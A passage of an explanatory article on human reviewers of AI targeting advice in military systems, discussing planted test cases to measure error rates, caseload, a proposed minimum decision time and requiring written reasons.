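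None of the three studies tested planting errors, which means slipping cases with known answers into a reviewer's work. This could give analysts the feedback they normally lack and give commanders a measured error rate, but a precise rate would require many cases. If a reviewer approved two of 20 planted false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 32 per cent. Ten out of 100 would narrow the range to between 5 and 18 per cent. The method is safest in training, because a false target in a live system could lead to a real strike. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted cases and check the others less carefully.

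The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of caseload, because every participant had the same small number of cases. Horowitz and Kahn found slightly more switching in the harder aircraft rounds, but they varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the effect of time alone is unclear. In the drone task, participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, but it contained nothing that could settle the question, and the extra time did not stop them from following random advice.

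ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. That might prevent a reflexive click, but people in the aircraft survey had at least seven seconds just to identify the aircraft, and many still accepted bad advice. An Israeli officer reported that reviews in Gaza took 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think this account was probably wrong, but even 20 seconds would leave little time to consult another source. A limit on cases per shift would be more useful if it left time for such checks.

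These studies also don't test the effect of requiring reviewers to write down their reasons. Having to name a source other than the software might prompt a reviewer to look for one. A tired reviewer could just as easily paste the same sentence into every file, and a sincere one might give a reason they thought of only after seeing the advice. Supervisors could detect some of this by comparing each reason with the reviewer's first answer, if the system saved it.
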